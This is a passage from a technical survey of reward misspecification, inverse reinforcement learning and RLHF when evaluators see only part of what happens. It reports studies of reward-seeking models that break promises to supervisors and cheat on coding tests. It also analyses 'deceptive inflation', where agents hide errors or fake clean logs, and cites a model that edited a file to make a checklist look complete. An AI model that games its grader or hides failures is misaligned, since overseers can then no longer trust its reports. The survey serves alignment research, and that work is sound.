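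In RLHF for chatbots, the two penalties are the same because the usual model treats a complete answer as a single action. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for language agents that use tools over many turns. If the reward depends only on the files and databases that such an agent changes, the table suggests measuring visit counts on those instead of on whole transcripts.

| Result | Restated version | Verdict |
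|---|---|---|
| Unhackable pairs are equivalent or include a trivial reward | Hidden states or objective over histories, agent with memory | Carries over |
| | Hidden states, discounted reward, randomised memoryless policies | Carries over |
| Finite sets of policies allow exceptions | Histories as states, runs of fixed length | Carries over, though random observations leave only near-equivalent proxies |
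| No free lunch with corrupt rewards | Hidden states, objective over histories | Carries over |
| A majority vote recovers the true reward | Hidden states | False without the assumption |
| | Histories as states, no restarts | True but uninformative |
| Correlated-proxy bound | Hidden states, visit counts of the real states | Carries over |
| | Hidden states, visit counts of observations | False without the assumption |
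| | Histories as states | Carries over with a changed bound |

### Do trained models side with the grader?

These theorems don't predict whether a trained model will follow the proxy or the true reward when the two disagree. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured this for language models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They call a model reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards.

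A model that tries to satisfy its grader and one that tries to satisfy its developers behave alike as long as the grader and developers want the same thing. To distinguish these motives, the researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards a certain coding style and OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. The more the copies' behaviour differs in the direction their graders reward, the more reward-seeking the model is. Describing the grader in a prompt would be less reliable, because the model might recognise the test.

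The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), applies this to four checkpoints from a single reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training. For each checkpoint, the researchers trained 36 copies, covering three coding styles, six pairs of authorities and both directions, and tested them on 14 coding evaluations. On average, later checkpoints sided more with the grader, while preferences between the other authorities changed little. The increase was clear on short Python tasks, but the evidence was mixed on an evaluation where the model works as an agent on programming exercises.

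Another test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, and then needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% |

The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that taught them to cheat on coding tests. For gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 percentage points to 86 after that training. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15.

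In the promise test, the grader and the leadership rank two behaviours in opposite orders, so their preferences form a hackable pair by design. The experiment measures which behaviour the model chooses, which requires no assumption about states or Markov transitions. It doesn't test how much true reward a model loses when trained on a hackable proxy, or whether a penalty on visit counts would prevent the loss. It would be difficult to use such a penalty to distinguish a reward-seeking model from an honest one, because the two can have identical visit counts where the grader and the developers agree.

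The trend comes from one run of one model family, and vigji's test of Olmo 3 found no such effect. Training on the documents may also have changed more than the model's beliefs about the grader. Most of the tasks were short. Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes failed to recall the invented facts while working on a task, and they suspect that this failure is more common in complex environments. A small gap on a long task could mean either that the model isn't reward-seeking or that it didn't recall what the grader supposedly rewarded.

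## Recovering a reward from observed behaviour

Designers could have a program infer a reward from what people do instead of writing it down themselves, an approach called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). IRL usually assumes that a demonstrator, such as a person, follows a policy in a known MDP, and looks for the reward that explains the policy. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application, in which Google Maps learned route preferences from 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16–24%.

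If the aim is only to imitate the demonstrator, any reward that produces the same behaviour will do. But someone who wants to know what a person actually prefers needs the right reward, as Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. An AI system that pursues the wrong reward may do well where people gave demonstrations and badly elsewhere.

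### Why many rewards fit one policy

A reward of 0 everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) separate harmless ambiguities, such as adding a constant to every reward or changing the units, from ambiguities that matter in other environments. They prove that an experimenter who can freely choose the transitions between states needs only a few environments to remove the ambiguities that matter, unless the true reward is constant.

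The best-known ambiguity within one environment is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. Pick any number h(s) for each state, and add γh(s′) − h(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′. Over a run that starts in s₀, the additions come to

(γh(s₁) − h(s₀)) + γ(γh(s₂) − h(s₁)) + γ²(γh(s₃) − h(s₂)) + …

Everything cancels except −h(s₀). The value of every policy from s₀ therefore changes by the same amount, and their ranking stays the same.

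For example, the three-room robot earns 1 for each step it begins in room 3. Let γ = 0.9, and let h be 10 for room 3 and 0 for the others. After shaping, the robot earns 9 for entering room 3, 0 for staying there and −9 for leaving, but it behaves as before.

Shaping is harmless in every environment with the same discount factor if the extra reward depends on where each step actually leads. But IRL often recovers a reward for state-action pairs, which would give the robot 9 for going right in room 2. If someone then locks the door to room 3, a robot trained on this reward will push against the door forever, for a total of 90. Rawat and Rust point out more generally that rewards fitting the same behaviour can predict different behaviour once the transitions change.

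### What a noisy demonstrator reveals

An optimal policy shows which action is best in each state but not by how much. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study a demonstrator that reveals more because it chooses partly at random. It maximises its discounted reward plus λ times the entropy of its choices, a measure of how random they are. Its policy then satisfies

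λ log π(a|s) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′) − V(s)

where V is its value function, including the entropy bonus. We can observe π and T but not V. Rearranging gives

R(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s, a, s′) v(s′)

Cao and colleagues prove that for any function v on the states, this reward produces the observed policy and has v as its value function, and that no reward of any other form produces that policy. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk unknown values, but the policy gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers, so n values remain free.

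Suppose a robot can stay in its room or move between a kitchen and a hall, and it does each half the time. Let λ = 1 and γ = 0.9. The table gives two of the rewards that fit this behaviour, with the same constant added to every entry.

| Action | v is 0 in both rooms | v is 10 in the kitchen and 0 in the hall |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the kitchen | 0 | 1 |
| Leave the kitchen | 0 | 10 |
| Stay in the hall | 0 | 0 |
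| Leave the hall | 0 | −9 |

An observer could tell the two rewards apart by watching a less patient robot. With γ = 0.5, the robot still chooses at random under the first reward, but under the second it leaves the kitchen 98% of the time and stays in the hall 98% of the time.

Observing both robots determines the reward up to a constant. Suppose a different reward also fits both policies. Let D be the change in the patient robot's value for the kitchen relative to the hall, and let D′ be the same change for the other robot. The robots share a reward, so the formula must give the same change in each entry of the table for both robots. Comparing the entries for staying in the two rooms gives 0.1D = 0.5D′. Comparing leaving the kitchen with staying there gives 0.9D = 0.5D′. Both equations hold only if D and D′ are 0, so the new reward differs from the old one by at most a constant. In this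 example, any two different discount factors would give the same result.

Cao and colleagues show that behaviour observed under two discount factors, or two sets of transitions, identifies the reward up to a constant if the actions affect the next state in varied enough ways. The earlier task of lighting two rooms in different colours fails this condition because the robot alternates between the rooms whatever it does with the lamps. Its choices therefore don't depend on its discount factor, and observing it under a second one adds no information about the reward.

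Another ambiguity appears if the reward can depend on the next state, as Skalse and Abate allow. If a door opens 80% of the time, a reward of 1 for getting through and a reward of 0.8 for trying produce the same behaviour, because both average 0.8 per attempt. Repairing the door raises the first average but not the second, so the behaviour can then differ.

### When the demonstrator can't see the state

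The formula for R needs one value of v for each state the demonstrator can distinguish. If the demonstrator acts on beliefs, v becomes a function on beliefs, and there can be infinitely many beliefs, so the ambiguity seems to grow enormously.

Recovering a reward from observed behaviour does not depend on the Markov decision process (MDP) assumption if the reward depends on the hidden state and the learner sees the same observations as the demonstrator. *Structural Estimation of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Chang, Garcia and colleagues, 2020) proves that the data then determine the hidden transitions and the remaining rewards, given the rewards for one reference action, the discount factor, the distribution of the random part of the rewards, the starting belief and the number of hidden states. An MDP also requires all of these except the last two.

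A reward on hidden states is linear in the belief, which keeps the ambiguity the same size as in the MDP. Suppose adding a bounded function h to v changes the reward for some action by an amount that is also linear in the belief. Then h equals the expected discounted sum of the changes that would accrue if the demonstrator repeated that action forever. The expected future belief is linear in the current one, so h must be linear too, and one number per hidden state determines it. The ambiguity grows only if the reward may be any function of beliefs.

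Treating a demonstrator who can't see the state as if they could gives wrong answers. Chang and colleagues simulated 3,000 buses whose operator couldn't see the condition of the engines and had to decide when to replace them. The true maintenance cost was 0.2 for a good engine and 1.2 for a bad one. Their method recovered both figures, whereas an MDP with mileage as its state gave a single cost of 1.1. The POMDP model also fitted real bus records much better than the MDP did.

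### When the learner can't see what the demonstrator sees

Economists have studied this case for decades. Their models, as Rawat and Rust explain, assume that the agent sees a random shock to the payoff of each action and picks the best action, while the observer sees the choice but not the shocks. If the shocks follow a particular distribution and are independent from step to step given the observed state, the choice probabilities are the same as for Cao and colleagues' demonstrator. The result about v therefore also holds for this kind of hidden information.

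Inferring a reward by treating hidden information as noise fails when the information doesn't fit the assumed form of noise. Suppose a driver listens to traffic reports that the observer can't hear. The main road is worth 100 when it is clear and 0 when it is jammed, each half the time, and the back road is always worth 5. The driver takes the main road when it is clear and the back road when it isn't, so each road is chosen half the time. An observer who treats this variation as noise concludes that the roads are equally good, although the main road is worth 50 on average. The driver would behave the same way if a clear main road were worth only 6, so more records of the same choices wouldn't help.

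A demonstrator may also have false beliefs. Someone who carries an umbrella on a dry day may hate getting wet or may have misread the forecast. Rawat and Rust note that researchers can't identify both rewards and beliefs from behaviour alone. Economists often make the strong assumption that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Researchers can instead infer beliefs from choices when the reward is known, as with professional tennis players trying to win a game.

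### Counting unknowns on a tree

The third case is a reward that depends on the whole history. If we treat each history as a state, v can take any value at each history, and a second discount factor no longer removes the ambiguity.

Two demonstrators act on the earlier tree, which has three steps, two actions and 15 histories. They have the same reward function but different discount factors. There are 14 rewards, one for each action in each unfinished history. Each history has one unknown continuation value per demonstrator, which makes 30 unknowns. Each of the 14 rewards must be the same for both demonstrators, which gives 14 equations and leaves 16 unknowns free.

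The two policies don't rule out any reward. Whatever the 14 rewards are, we can choose values for the eight final histories that make each demonstrator behave as observed. This case arises when the record ends before the demonstrators finish their work.

If the run really ends after three steps, the final values are all 0. That leaves 14 unknowns and 14 equations, which looks like enough, but the equations overlap. Suppose the discount factors are 0.5 and 0.8, and the first action is left or right. Add 0.4 to the reward for going left, −1.3 to every reward on the second step after that, and 1 to every reward on the third. The value of going left changes by

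- 0.4 − 1.3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.25 = 0 for the first demonstrator
- 0.4 − 1.3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.64 = 0 for the second

Later choices don't change either, because every option at a given step gains or loses the same amount. But for an agent with γ = 0.1, going left is now worth 0.28 more. We can make this change as large as we like by scaling up all three additions.

For a run of T steps, the change in value is a polynomial in γ of degree up to T − 1, so it can equal 0 at T − 1 different discount factors. Identifying the reward on such a tree therefore takes T discount factors, and even then the reward at each step is determined only up to its own constant. Those constants are harmless if all runs have the same length. A 20-step task would require 20 demonstrators with the same reward and different discount factors.

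The other remedies also fail on a tree of histories. Amin and Singh's experimenter must be able to connect any state to any other, but a history can be reached only through its own earlier steps. Cao and colleagues prove a separate theorem for runs of fixed length in which the reward doesn't depend on the time step. It requires that the agent can return to its starting state, which is impossible on a tree, since otherwise that state keeps its own free constant. Estimating the policy is also harder, because the learner would need many runs from the same start.

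If a language agent's goal may depend on its transcript in any way, the agent's choices reveal very little about that goal. Anyone trying to infer the goal from transcripts has to assume some structure, such as that the goal depends on the transcript only through a small memory. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, assume that the reward comes from a reward machine with a known limit on its number of memory states. They prove that the policy up to a finite depth then identifies the machine, except for differences that such a policy can't reveal.

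### Demonstrators who change their minds

The results so far assume the usual exponential discounting, with weights 1, γ, γ² and so on. Behavioural research suggests that hyperbolic discounting, with weights such as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, describes people better, but the fifth axiom of Bowling and colleagues rules it out.

Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate this with a gym. Buying a membership gives a reward of −1, exercising on the next step gives −16, and the step after that gives 30. At the start, buying a membership and then exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home, worth 0. After buying, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

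What an agent does depends on how it deals with this change of mind:

- A resolute agent sticks to its first plan, buying the membership and exercising.
- A naïve agent buys the membership, expecting to exercise, and then goes home.
- A sophisticated agent foresees that it would go home, so it never buys.

A resolute agent may need to track the time to know what its original plan requires, so there may be no stationary policy that carries out the plan, even in a finite MDP with fully observable states.

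For noisy versions of the naïve and sophisticated agents, behaviour determines the reward up to a modified form of potential shaping, still with one free number per state. The modification is necessary because the terms in ordinary potential shaping cancel only under exponential discounting. Under other kinds of discounting, two later rewards that balance when viewed from one step may not balance when viewed from an earlier step, so earlier rewards need their own corrections.

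The ambiguity matters when an AI system uses the inferred reward with a different discount function. Suppose we subtract 1 from the reward for one action on the first step and add 2 to every reward in the next state, which is reachable only through that action. For a person who gives the two steps weights of 1 and 1/2, the action's value changes by −1 + 1 = 0, so their behaviour stays the same. For a robot with γ = 0.9, the action's value rises by 0.8. If both changes were scaled up by a large enough factor, the robot would choose that action even if the person's true reward strongly favoured another.

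Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises in nearly every environment where runs have limited length, for all three kinds of agent, whenever the two discount functions give different weights to the next step. This includes the case where a person and a robot both discount exponentially but at different rates. An AI system meant to plan more patiently than people do therefore can't rely on a reward inferred from their behaviour in one environment. Treating histories as states doesn't avoid the problem, since the resulting process is still an MDP with runs of limited length.

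### Values or irrationality?

All these methods assume a known link between reward and behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider a learner that must infer this link too. They call the link a planner, which is any function that turns a reward into a policy, and it includes all of a person's biases. A person who smokes and says they want to stop may value their health and plan badly, or value smoking and plan well.

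Without assumptions about the planner, any reward fits any policy, because some planner ignores the reward and always outputs that policy. One might hope that preferring simple explanations would rule out such cases. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward. They argue that three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation of the policy can be:

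- The person wants nothing, and the planner always outputs the observed policy.
- The person wants exactly what they do at each moment, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person wants the opposite of everything they do, and the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

A sensible account of human values and biases would be longer because it would contain more information than the policy alone. For any sensible account, there is also another of about the same length in which the person has the opposite values and chooses actions that satisfy those values as little as possible.

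The main weakness is that program length depends on the programming language, and some contrived languages make the sensible account shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore state these results for "reasonable" languages and don't claim a full proof. Their argument still shows why more data isn't enough. Observing someone in new environments can remove the ambiguities in Cao and colleagues' setting, but the reversed account predicts the same behaviour as the sensible one in every environment.

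The paper describes the environment as an MDP, but a footnote explains that this is for convenience and that the results also cover hidden states and dependence on history. The proofs only combine planners and rewards, so they don't need Markov transitions. Recovering the reward requires assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which behaviour alone can't supply. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they must share some of these assumptions.

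| Result | Restated version | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A noisy policy fixes the reward up to one number per state | Demonstrator acts on beliefs, reward on hidden states, learner shares the observations | Carries over |
| | Learner can't see lasting information that the demonstrator uses | False without the assumption |
| | Reward depends on the whole history | Carries over with a changed bound: one number per history |
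| Two suitable discount factors identify the reward up to a constant | Histories as states, three or more steps | True but uninformative |
| A few chosen environments identify the reward | Histories as states | True but uninformative |
| A reward inferred under one discount function can mislead an agent with another | Histories as states, runs of limited length | Carries over |
| Simplicity can't separate values from irrationality | Hidden states, objective over histories | Carries over |

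### Acting on an ambiguous reward

Different rewards can explain a person's behaviour equally well, but most inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods pick one that fits and treat it as the true reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose keeping the whole set of rewards that fit and choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case loss over that set.

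| Plan | Value under the first reward | Value under the second reward | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| B | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 8 | 10 |

A method that picks the first reward chooses plan A and may lose 8. The robust choice is plan B, which loses 2 either way. Lazzati and Metelli use this smallest worst-case loss to measure how uninformative the data are for the task. If this loss is too high, the designers need more data before they deploy the robot.

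The paper works with MDPs of fixed length, but the principle requires only a set of candidate objectives and a way to calculate the loss under each. It also applies when states are hidden or objectives depend on history, although a larger set of candidates can make the worst case much worse. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) applies the idea of a feasible reward set to demonstrators who aren't optimal.

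The set of rewards also needs limits. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) gives an example in which, without a bound on the rewards, every policy has an unlimited worst-case loss in a new environment. The two-state robot shows how this can happen, since v in the kitchen could be 10 or 10 million without changing the robot's behaviour. Lazzati and Metelli restrict each reward to between 0 and 1. If the objective depends on history, such a limit still allows a different reward for every history, so a robust agent may have no plan with an acceptable worst case unless its designers also restrict how the objective can depend on the past.

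## Recovering a reward from a human who sees only part of what happened

Asking people to compare complete runs avoids much of the ambiguity that demonstrations leave. A demonstration shows only what someone chose to do, but people can also compare runs that nobody would choose. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on such comparisons.

### What comparisons reveal

In the standard model from the first section, a person who sees everything prefers run x to run y with probability P = σ(β(G(x) − G(y))). A learner that knows β can solve for the difference in return:

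G(x) − G(y) = (1 ÷ β) × log(P ÷ (1 − P))

With β = 1, someone who prefers x to y 73% of the time values x at 1 more than y. If they prefer a third run, z, to y only 12% of the time, z is worth 2 less than y. The returns of x, y and z are therefore 1, 0 and −2, plus an unknown but harmless constant. Lang and colleagues take this result from a 2023 paper by Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and others, which proves that comparisons determine the return up to a constant.

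The theorem also covers history-dependent objectives. On the three-step tree from the last section, the policies of two demonstrators ruled out no reward, but comparing one complete history with each of the other seven many times determines all eight returns. Longer trees have too many histories to compare, so in practice a learner has to generalise from a small share of them.

### When the person sees only a log

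In the model of Lang and colleagues, the agent sees the full state, but the evaluator sees only a log of the run and scores it by its expected return under their belief B about what happened:

G_obs(run) = Σ B(run′ | log) G(run′)

The sum covers every run′ the evaluator considers possible. Standard RLHF assumes the evaluator saw the full runs, so it learns G_obs instead of G. Training then maximises J_obs, the average of G_obs, which measures how good the agent's behaviour looks. The true value J is the average of G. This result assumes unlimited comparisons, a learner that can fit any function of the run, and observations fully determined by the state.

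For example, an agent installs a graphics driver, which is worth 1. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, a toolkit for computing on graphics cards. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, so that a failure leaves the same log as stopping. The user dislikes hidden failures, so they subtract 6 instead of 5, for a total of 1 − 6 = −5. When the log ends after the driver, the user believes with probability h that the agent hid a failure, and estimates the total reward as (1 − h) × 1 + h × (−5) = 1 − 6h.

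| After installing the driver | True value (50% chance of success) | How it looks (h = 0.5) | True value (10% chance of success) | How it looks (h = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try, and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try, and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

When the agent has a 50% chance of success, it should log its errors, but hiding them looks better to the user. When the chance is only 10%, it should stop, but a suspicious user would mistake the short log for a hidden failure, so RLHF trains the agent to make a visible attempt that will probably fail.

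Making the user more suspicious would solve the problem when success has a 50% chance, since logging errors looks best once h is above 5/6. But it can't help when the chance is below 1/3 and stopping is best. Hiding errors then always looks better than stopping, because it produces either the same log as stopping or a visible success.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The overestimation error of a run is G_obs − G when that is positive, and 0 otherwise. The underestimation error is G − G_obs when that is positive, and 0 otherwise. Lang and colleagues use the averages of these errors to define two failures, each relative to a reference policy:

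- Deceptive inflation: the policy has a higher average overestimation error and looks better.
- Overjustification: the policy has a lower average underestimation error but is truly worse.

Hiding errors in the 50% case is deceptive inflation, because it raises the average overestimation from 0 to 1.5. Making the visible attempt in the 10% case is overjustification. It lowers the average underestimation from 5.4 to 0 but also lowers the true value from 1 to −2.5.

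Theorem 4.5 describes how RLHF fails in this model when observations are deterministic. If π\* is truly optimal but doesn't maximise J_obs, and π_obs maximises J_obs but isn't truly optimal, then π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both, relative to π\*.

This follows because, for any policy, J_obs − J equals the average overestimation minus the average underestimation. Since π_obs has a higher J_obs and a lower J than π\*, this difference is larger for π_obs, so its average overestimation must be higher or its average underestimation lower.

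The proof uses only averages over runs, so it also holds for history-dependent objectives. It holds for an agent that can't see the full state too, if "optimal" means optimal among the policies available to that agent. In the CUDA example, seeing more than the human doesn't help the agent, because it decides whether to suppress errors before it knows whether the installation will work. The definition of deceptive inflation doesn't require intent to deceive.

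A user who knew the agent's policy and reasoned perfectly would not be misled on average. If they knew that the agent always hid its errors, they would take a short log as proof of failure. If the agent had a 50% chance of success, they would give the policy an average score of 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3, which is its true value. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. The user's beliefs would have to keep up with every change that training makes to the agent.

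In some environments, no way of answering comparisons leads to the right behaviour. Suppose an agent can install software honestly, which produces a clean log nine times in ten and a visible failure otherwise. It can also fake the installation, which always produces a clean log, or fail visibly on purpose. Faking scores highest if evaluators prefer clean logs, and failing on purpose scores highest if they prefer visible failures. The honest attempt never scores strictly highest, so giving evaluators better instructions wouldn't help unless they also saw more of what happened.

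### If the learner knows what the person believes

A learner that knows the person's beliefs can do better than standard RLHF, because it can work out which possible events each score refers to. Theorem 5.2 describes what it still can't learn. The choices reveal the expected return of every log, up to a constant. Another return function therefore fits the same choices if and only if it differs from the true one by a constant plus some G′ that meets two conditions:

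- G′ is itself the return of some reward on states.
- The expected value of G′ is 0 for every log, given the person's beliefs.

Lang and colleagues call the set of all such G′ the ambiguity. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If the user considers these two cases equally likely, adding 10 to the reward for success with errors suppressed and subtracting 10 from the reward for success with normal logging changes none of the user's choices. With a 50% chance of success, hiding errors is now worth 8 and logging them −1.5. Even with an exact model of the user's beliefs, a learner can therefore still train the agent to hide errors.

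The condition that G′ comes from a reward on states can remove the ambiguity. In another example from the paper, an agent installs Python and may then try to install NumPy, a Python library. The default log records only failures, so a silent success looks the same as stopping after Python. The learner can still work out the value of each:

1. Comparing an immediate failure with doing nothing gives the cost of a failure.
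2. Adding this cost back to the return of a run where NumPy visibly failed gives the return for stopping after Python.
3. The user's score for the silent log, together with their known beliefs, then gives the return for a silent success.

The second step assumes that a failure lowers the return by the same amount after Python as it does at the start, which need not be true if the objective depends on the history. More generally, if observations are deterministic and two runs produce the same log, there are fewer logs than runs, so some change to the returns leaves every log's expected return the same. Some ambiguity therefore always remains if the objective may depend on the history in any way. The comparison theorem didn't need a state-based reward, but that assumption matters when the person sees only part of what happened.

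Random noise in what the person sees can do less damage than having two different runs always look the same. Suppose two outcomes are worth −1 and 2, and the person sees the correct outcome two-thirds of the time and the other one otherwise. If both outcomes are equally likely beforehand, the expected returns after the two observations are 0 and 1. This gives the learner two equations for two unknowns, so it can recover −1 and 2, up to the usual additive constant.

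Theorem 5.4 covers a learner whose model of the person's beliefs is slightly wrong. If the true beliefs leave no ambiguity and the error in the assumed beliefs has size at most ρ, for small enough ρ, the error in the inferred return is at most

ρ × ‖G‖ × Q

where ‖G‖ is the size of the true return function, and Q is larger when the person's beliefs distinguish less well between runs. For the noisy example, the paper's general formula gives Q = 981. An error of 0.001 in the beliefs could then produce an error almost as large as the return itself. A sharper formula, for cases with as many observations as runs, gives 18. The theorem offers little practical reassurance without a good estimate of Q. It never applies to unrestricted objectives over histories when two runs always produce the same log, because the ambiguity is never zero.

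Lang and colleagues tested these ideas on the two installation examples with a simulated person. Standard RLHF learned a suboptimal policy in all four settings, while a learner given the person's true beliefs found the best policy in three. In the fourth, the CUDA example with a 50% chance of success, the ambiguity led the agent to keep hiding errors. The ambiguity was also present with a 10% chance of success, where the paper attributes the correct result to luck. These experiments check the calculations, but they used only 28 pairs of distinct runs and no real evaluators.

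### Beliefs about features

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) assume that people think in terms of features, such as whether the software works, since nobody reading a long log assigns a probability to every possible run. The return is a weighted sum of the features a run really has, and the person's score applies the same weights to the features they believe it has. A feature can depend on the whole history, as "asked permission before each deletion" does.

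Suppose a user cares about working software and dislikes long output. They score a long log that confirms success at 4. They score a silent log at 2.5, because they think the software has an even chance of working. Working software must then be worth 5 and long output −1, so a silent success is worth 5, although the user never sees a log that proves that it happened.

The calculation works because the features of every possible run are a weighted sum of the feature lists that different logs lead the user to believe. Lang and Forré prove that this condition is enough to determine the return. The condition fails if, for example, no log leads the user to believe that the agent asked permission. The proof also assumes the learner has the user's actual scores, although an appendix covers comparisons in a special case.

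Instead of the user's exact list of features, the learner can use a richer list that translates linearly into the user's features and gives the right beliefs after each observation. Lang and Forré suggest building such a list from the internal representations of a large AI model. The proposal is preliminary and would still require a way to find out what the user believes.

### Reactions that the learner can't see

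Even a person who sees everything may give feedback that depends on something hidden from the learner. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2024) models a reader whose internal state, such as frustration or confidence in the text, changes while they read and affects their feedback. The visible state has Markov transitions, but the internal state may depend on the entire past.

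The learner can average over the person's internal states, weighted by how likely each is given the visible history. Kausik and colleagues prove that this leaves the value of every policy unchanged, so the hidden reactions can be treated as a reward that depends on the history. Treating each history as a separate state would make the data needed grow exponentially with the length of a run. Their algorithms avoid this growth for learning transitions, and the rest of the data needed depends on how complicated the person's reactions can be.

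Feedback during a run can also help. One example is a combination lock that clicks after each correct digit, as long as all earlier digits were correct. With six digits and ten options for each, someone who learns only at the end whether the lock opens may need a million attempts. Reliable clicks reduce this to at most 60.

The comparison theorem still holds if what the person reads determines their internal state, but it can fail if their mood varies at random. Suppose a joke is worth 5 to a reader in 40% of moods and −3 in the rest, and a plain answer is always worth 0. The joke is worth 0.2 on average, but with β = 1 the reader prefers it only 43% of the time. A learner that ignores moods therefore infers that the plain answer is better by 0.3. This error arises because the average of σ over several differences isn't σ of the average difference. The result about J_obs requires deterministic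 observations for the same reason.

### Assistants that interfere with what people see

In the CUDA example, RLHF rewards the agent for how a run looks to the user. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) instead studies an assistant that shares the user's true reward. The assistant and the user each see only part of what happens, and only the user knows what the reward depends on.

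Such an assistant can have a reason to reveal errors. Suppose an installation works half the time and the system's log is off. The user can run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software works and −2 if it doesn't, or do nothing, which is worth 0. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the user does nothing. If the assistant turns the log on, the user runs the experiment only when the installation has worked, for an average of 0.5.

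But an assistant with the right goal may also hide information. Emmons and colleagues say that an action interferes with observations if another action has the same effects on the world and the reward but tells the user more. They identify three incentives to interfere:

- The assistant knows something it can't say. Suppose a user sees four available versions of a program, and only the assistant knows which one is compatible. Removing the other three from the list raises the user's chance of a correct choice from 25% to 100%.
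- The assistant wants to learn the user's preferences. It might disguise one of two similar computers as a different type to see which type the user picks.
- The user makes mistakes. A short summary that says only which of two options is better can lead to better choices than a full manual.

If the assistant can send the user everything it knows without penalty, some optimal pair of policies avoids the first kind of interference. If the user can also communicate freely with the assistant, the second kind is unnecessary too. Even without communication, a user who knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions learns more from the short list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that some optimal pair never interferes when we judge the assistant's whole policy by what a user who knows that policy can learn.

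The third incentive depends heavily on the model of human error. In the paper's example, the better option is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability, and the other is worth 0. Users who read the summary compare an expected 4 with 0, while users who read the manual know the exact values. If users choose by the same σ rule as in RLHF, with β = 1, they average 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. The average is lower with the manual because users often choose wrongly when they know that the difference is only 1. Real people might make different mistakes.

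| Result | Restated version | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons determine the return up to a constant | Hidden states for the agent, or objective over histories | Carries over |
| | Partial view for the human | False without the assumption |
| | Full view, but the human's mood varies at random | False without the assumption |
| Theorem 4.5: deceptive inflation or overjustification | Hidden states for the agent, or objective over histories | Carries over |
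| Theorem 5.2: what known beliefs leave undetermined | Objective over histories | Carries over with a changed bound, since the ambiguity can be larger |
| Theorem 5.4: small errors in beliefs do little harm | Objective over histories, two runs always produce the same log | True but uninformative |
| Some optimal assistant policy never interferes overall | Hidden states for both players | Carries over, since the theorem already allows them |

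### How well does the belief model fit real evaluators?

There is evidence that people reward behaviour that only looks good. Lang and Forré describe an early experiment in which evaluators watching a video of a simulated robot hand sometimes thought it had grasped a ball when it was only in front of the ball. They also cite work by Wen and colleagues in which language models misled people with limited time or expertise about the quality of answers and programs. In a test by Denison and colleagues, which they also cite, a language model edited a file to make a checklist look complete to a simulated evaluator.

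These cases support the basic prediction that training on human judgements favours behaviour that looks good. That prediction requires only that the judgements depend on what people notice. The cases don't test the assumption that people choose according to expected returns under a fixed belief. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is unrealistic, and that people in complex environments form beliefs only about some features of what happened. The methods that correct for a person's beliefs are therefore less well supported than the warning about standard RLHF.

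Showing people the full transcript may not be enough to restore the comparison theorem. Lang and Forré give the example of an evaluator who can read every line of a mathematical proof but can't tell whether it is correct. The same applies to someone who reviews thousands of lines of code in ten minutes. The theorem's assumption that the person sees everything has to mean that they correctly judge every feature that affects the return.

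Developers could measure how much evaluators misunderstand a run by asking them what they think happened and checking their answers against the full record. They would need to repeat this as training changes the agent, because the same short log can come from an honest agent that stopped early or from a later version that has learned to hide its errors.
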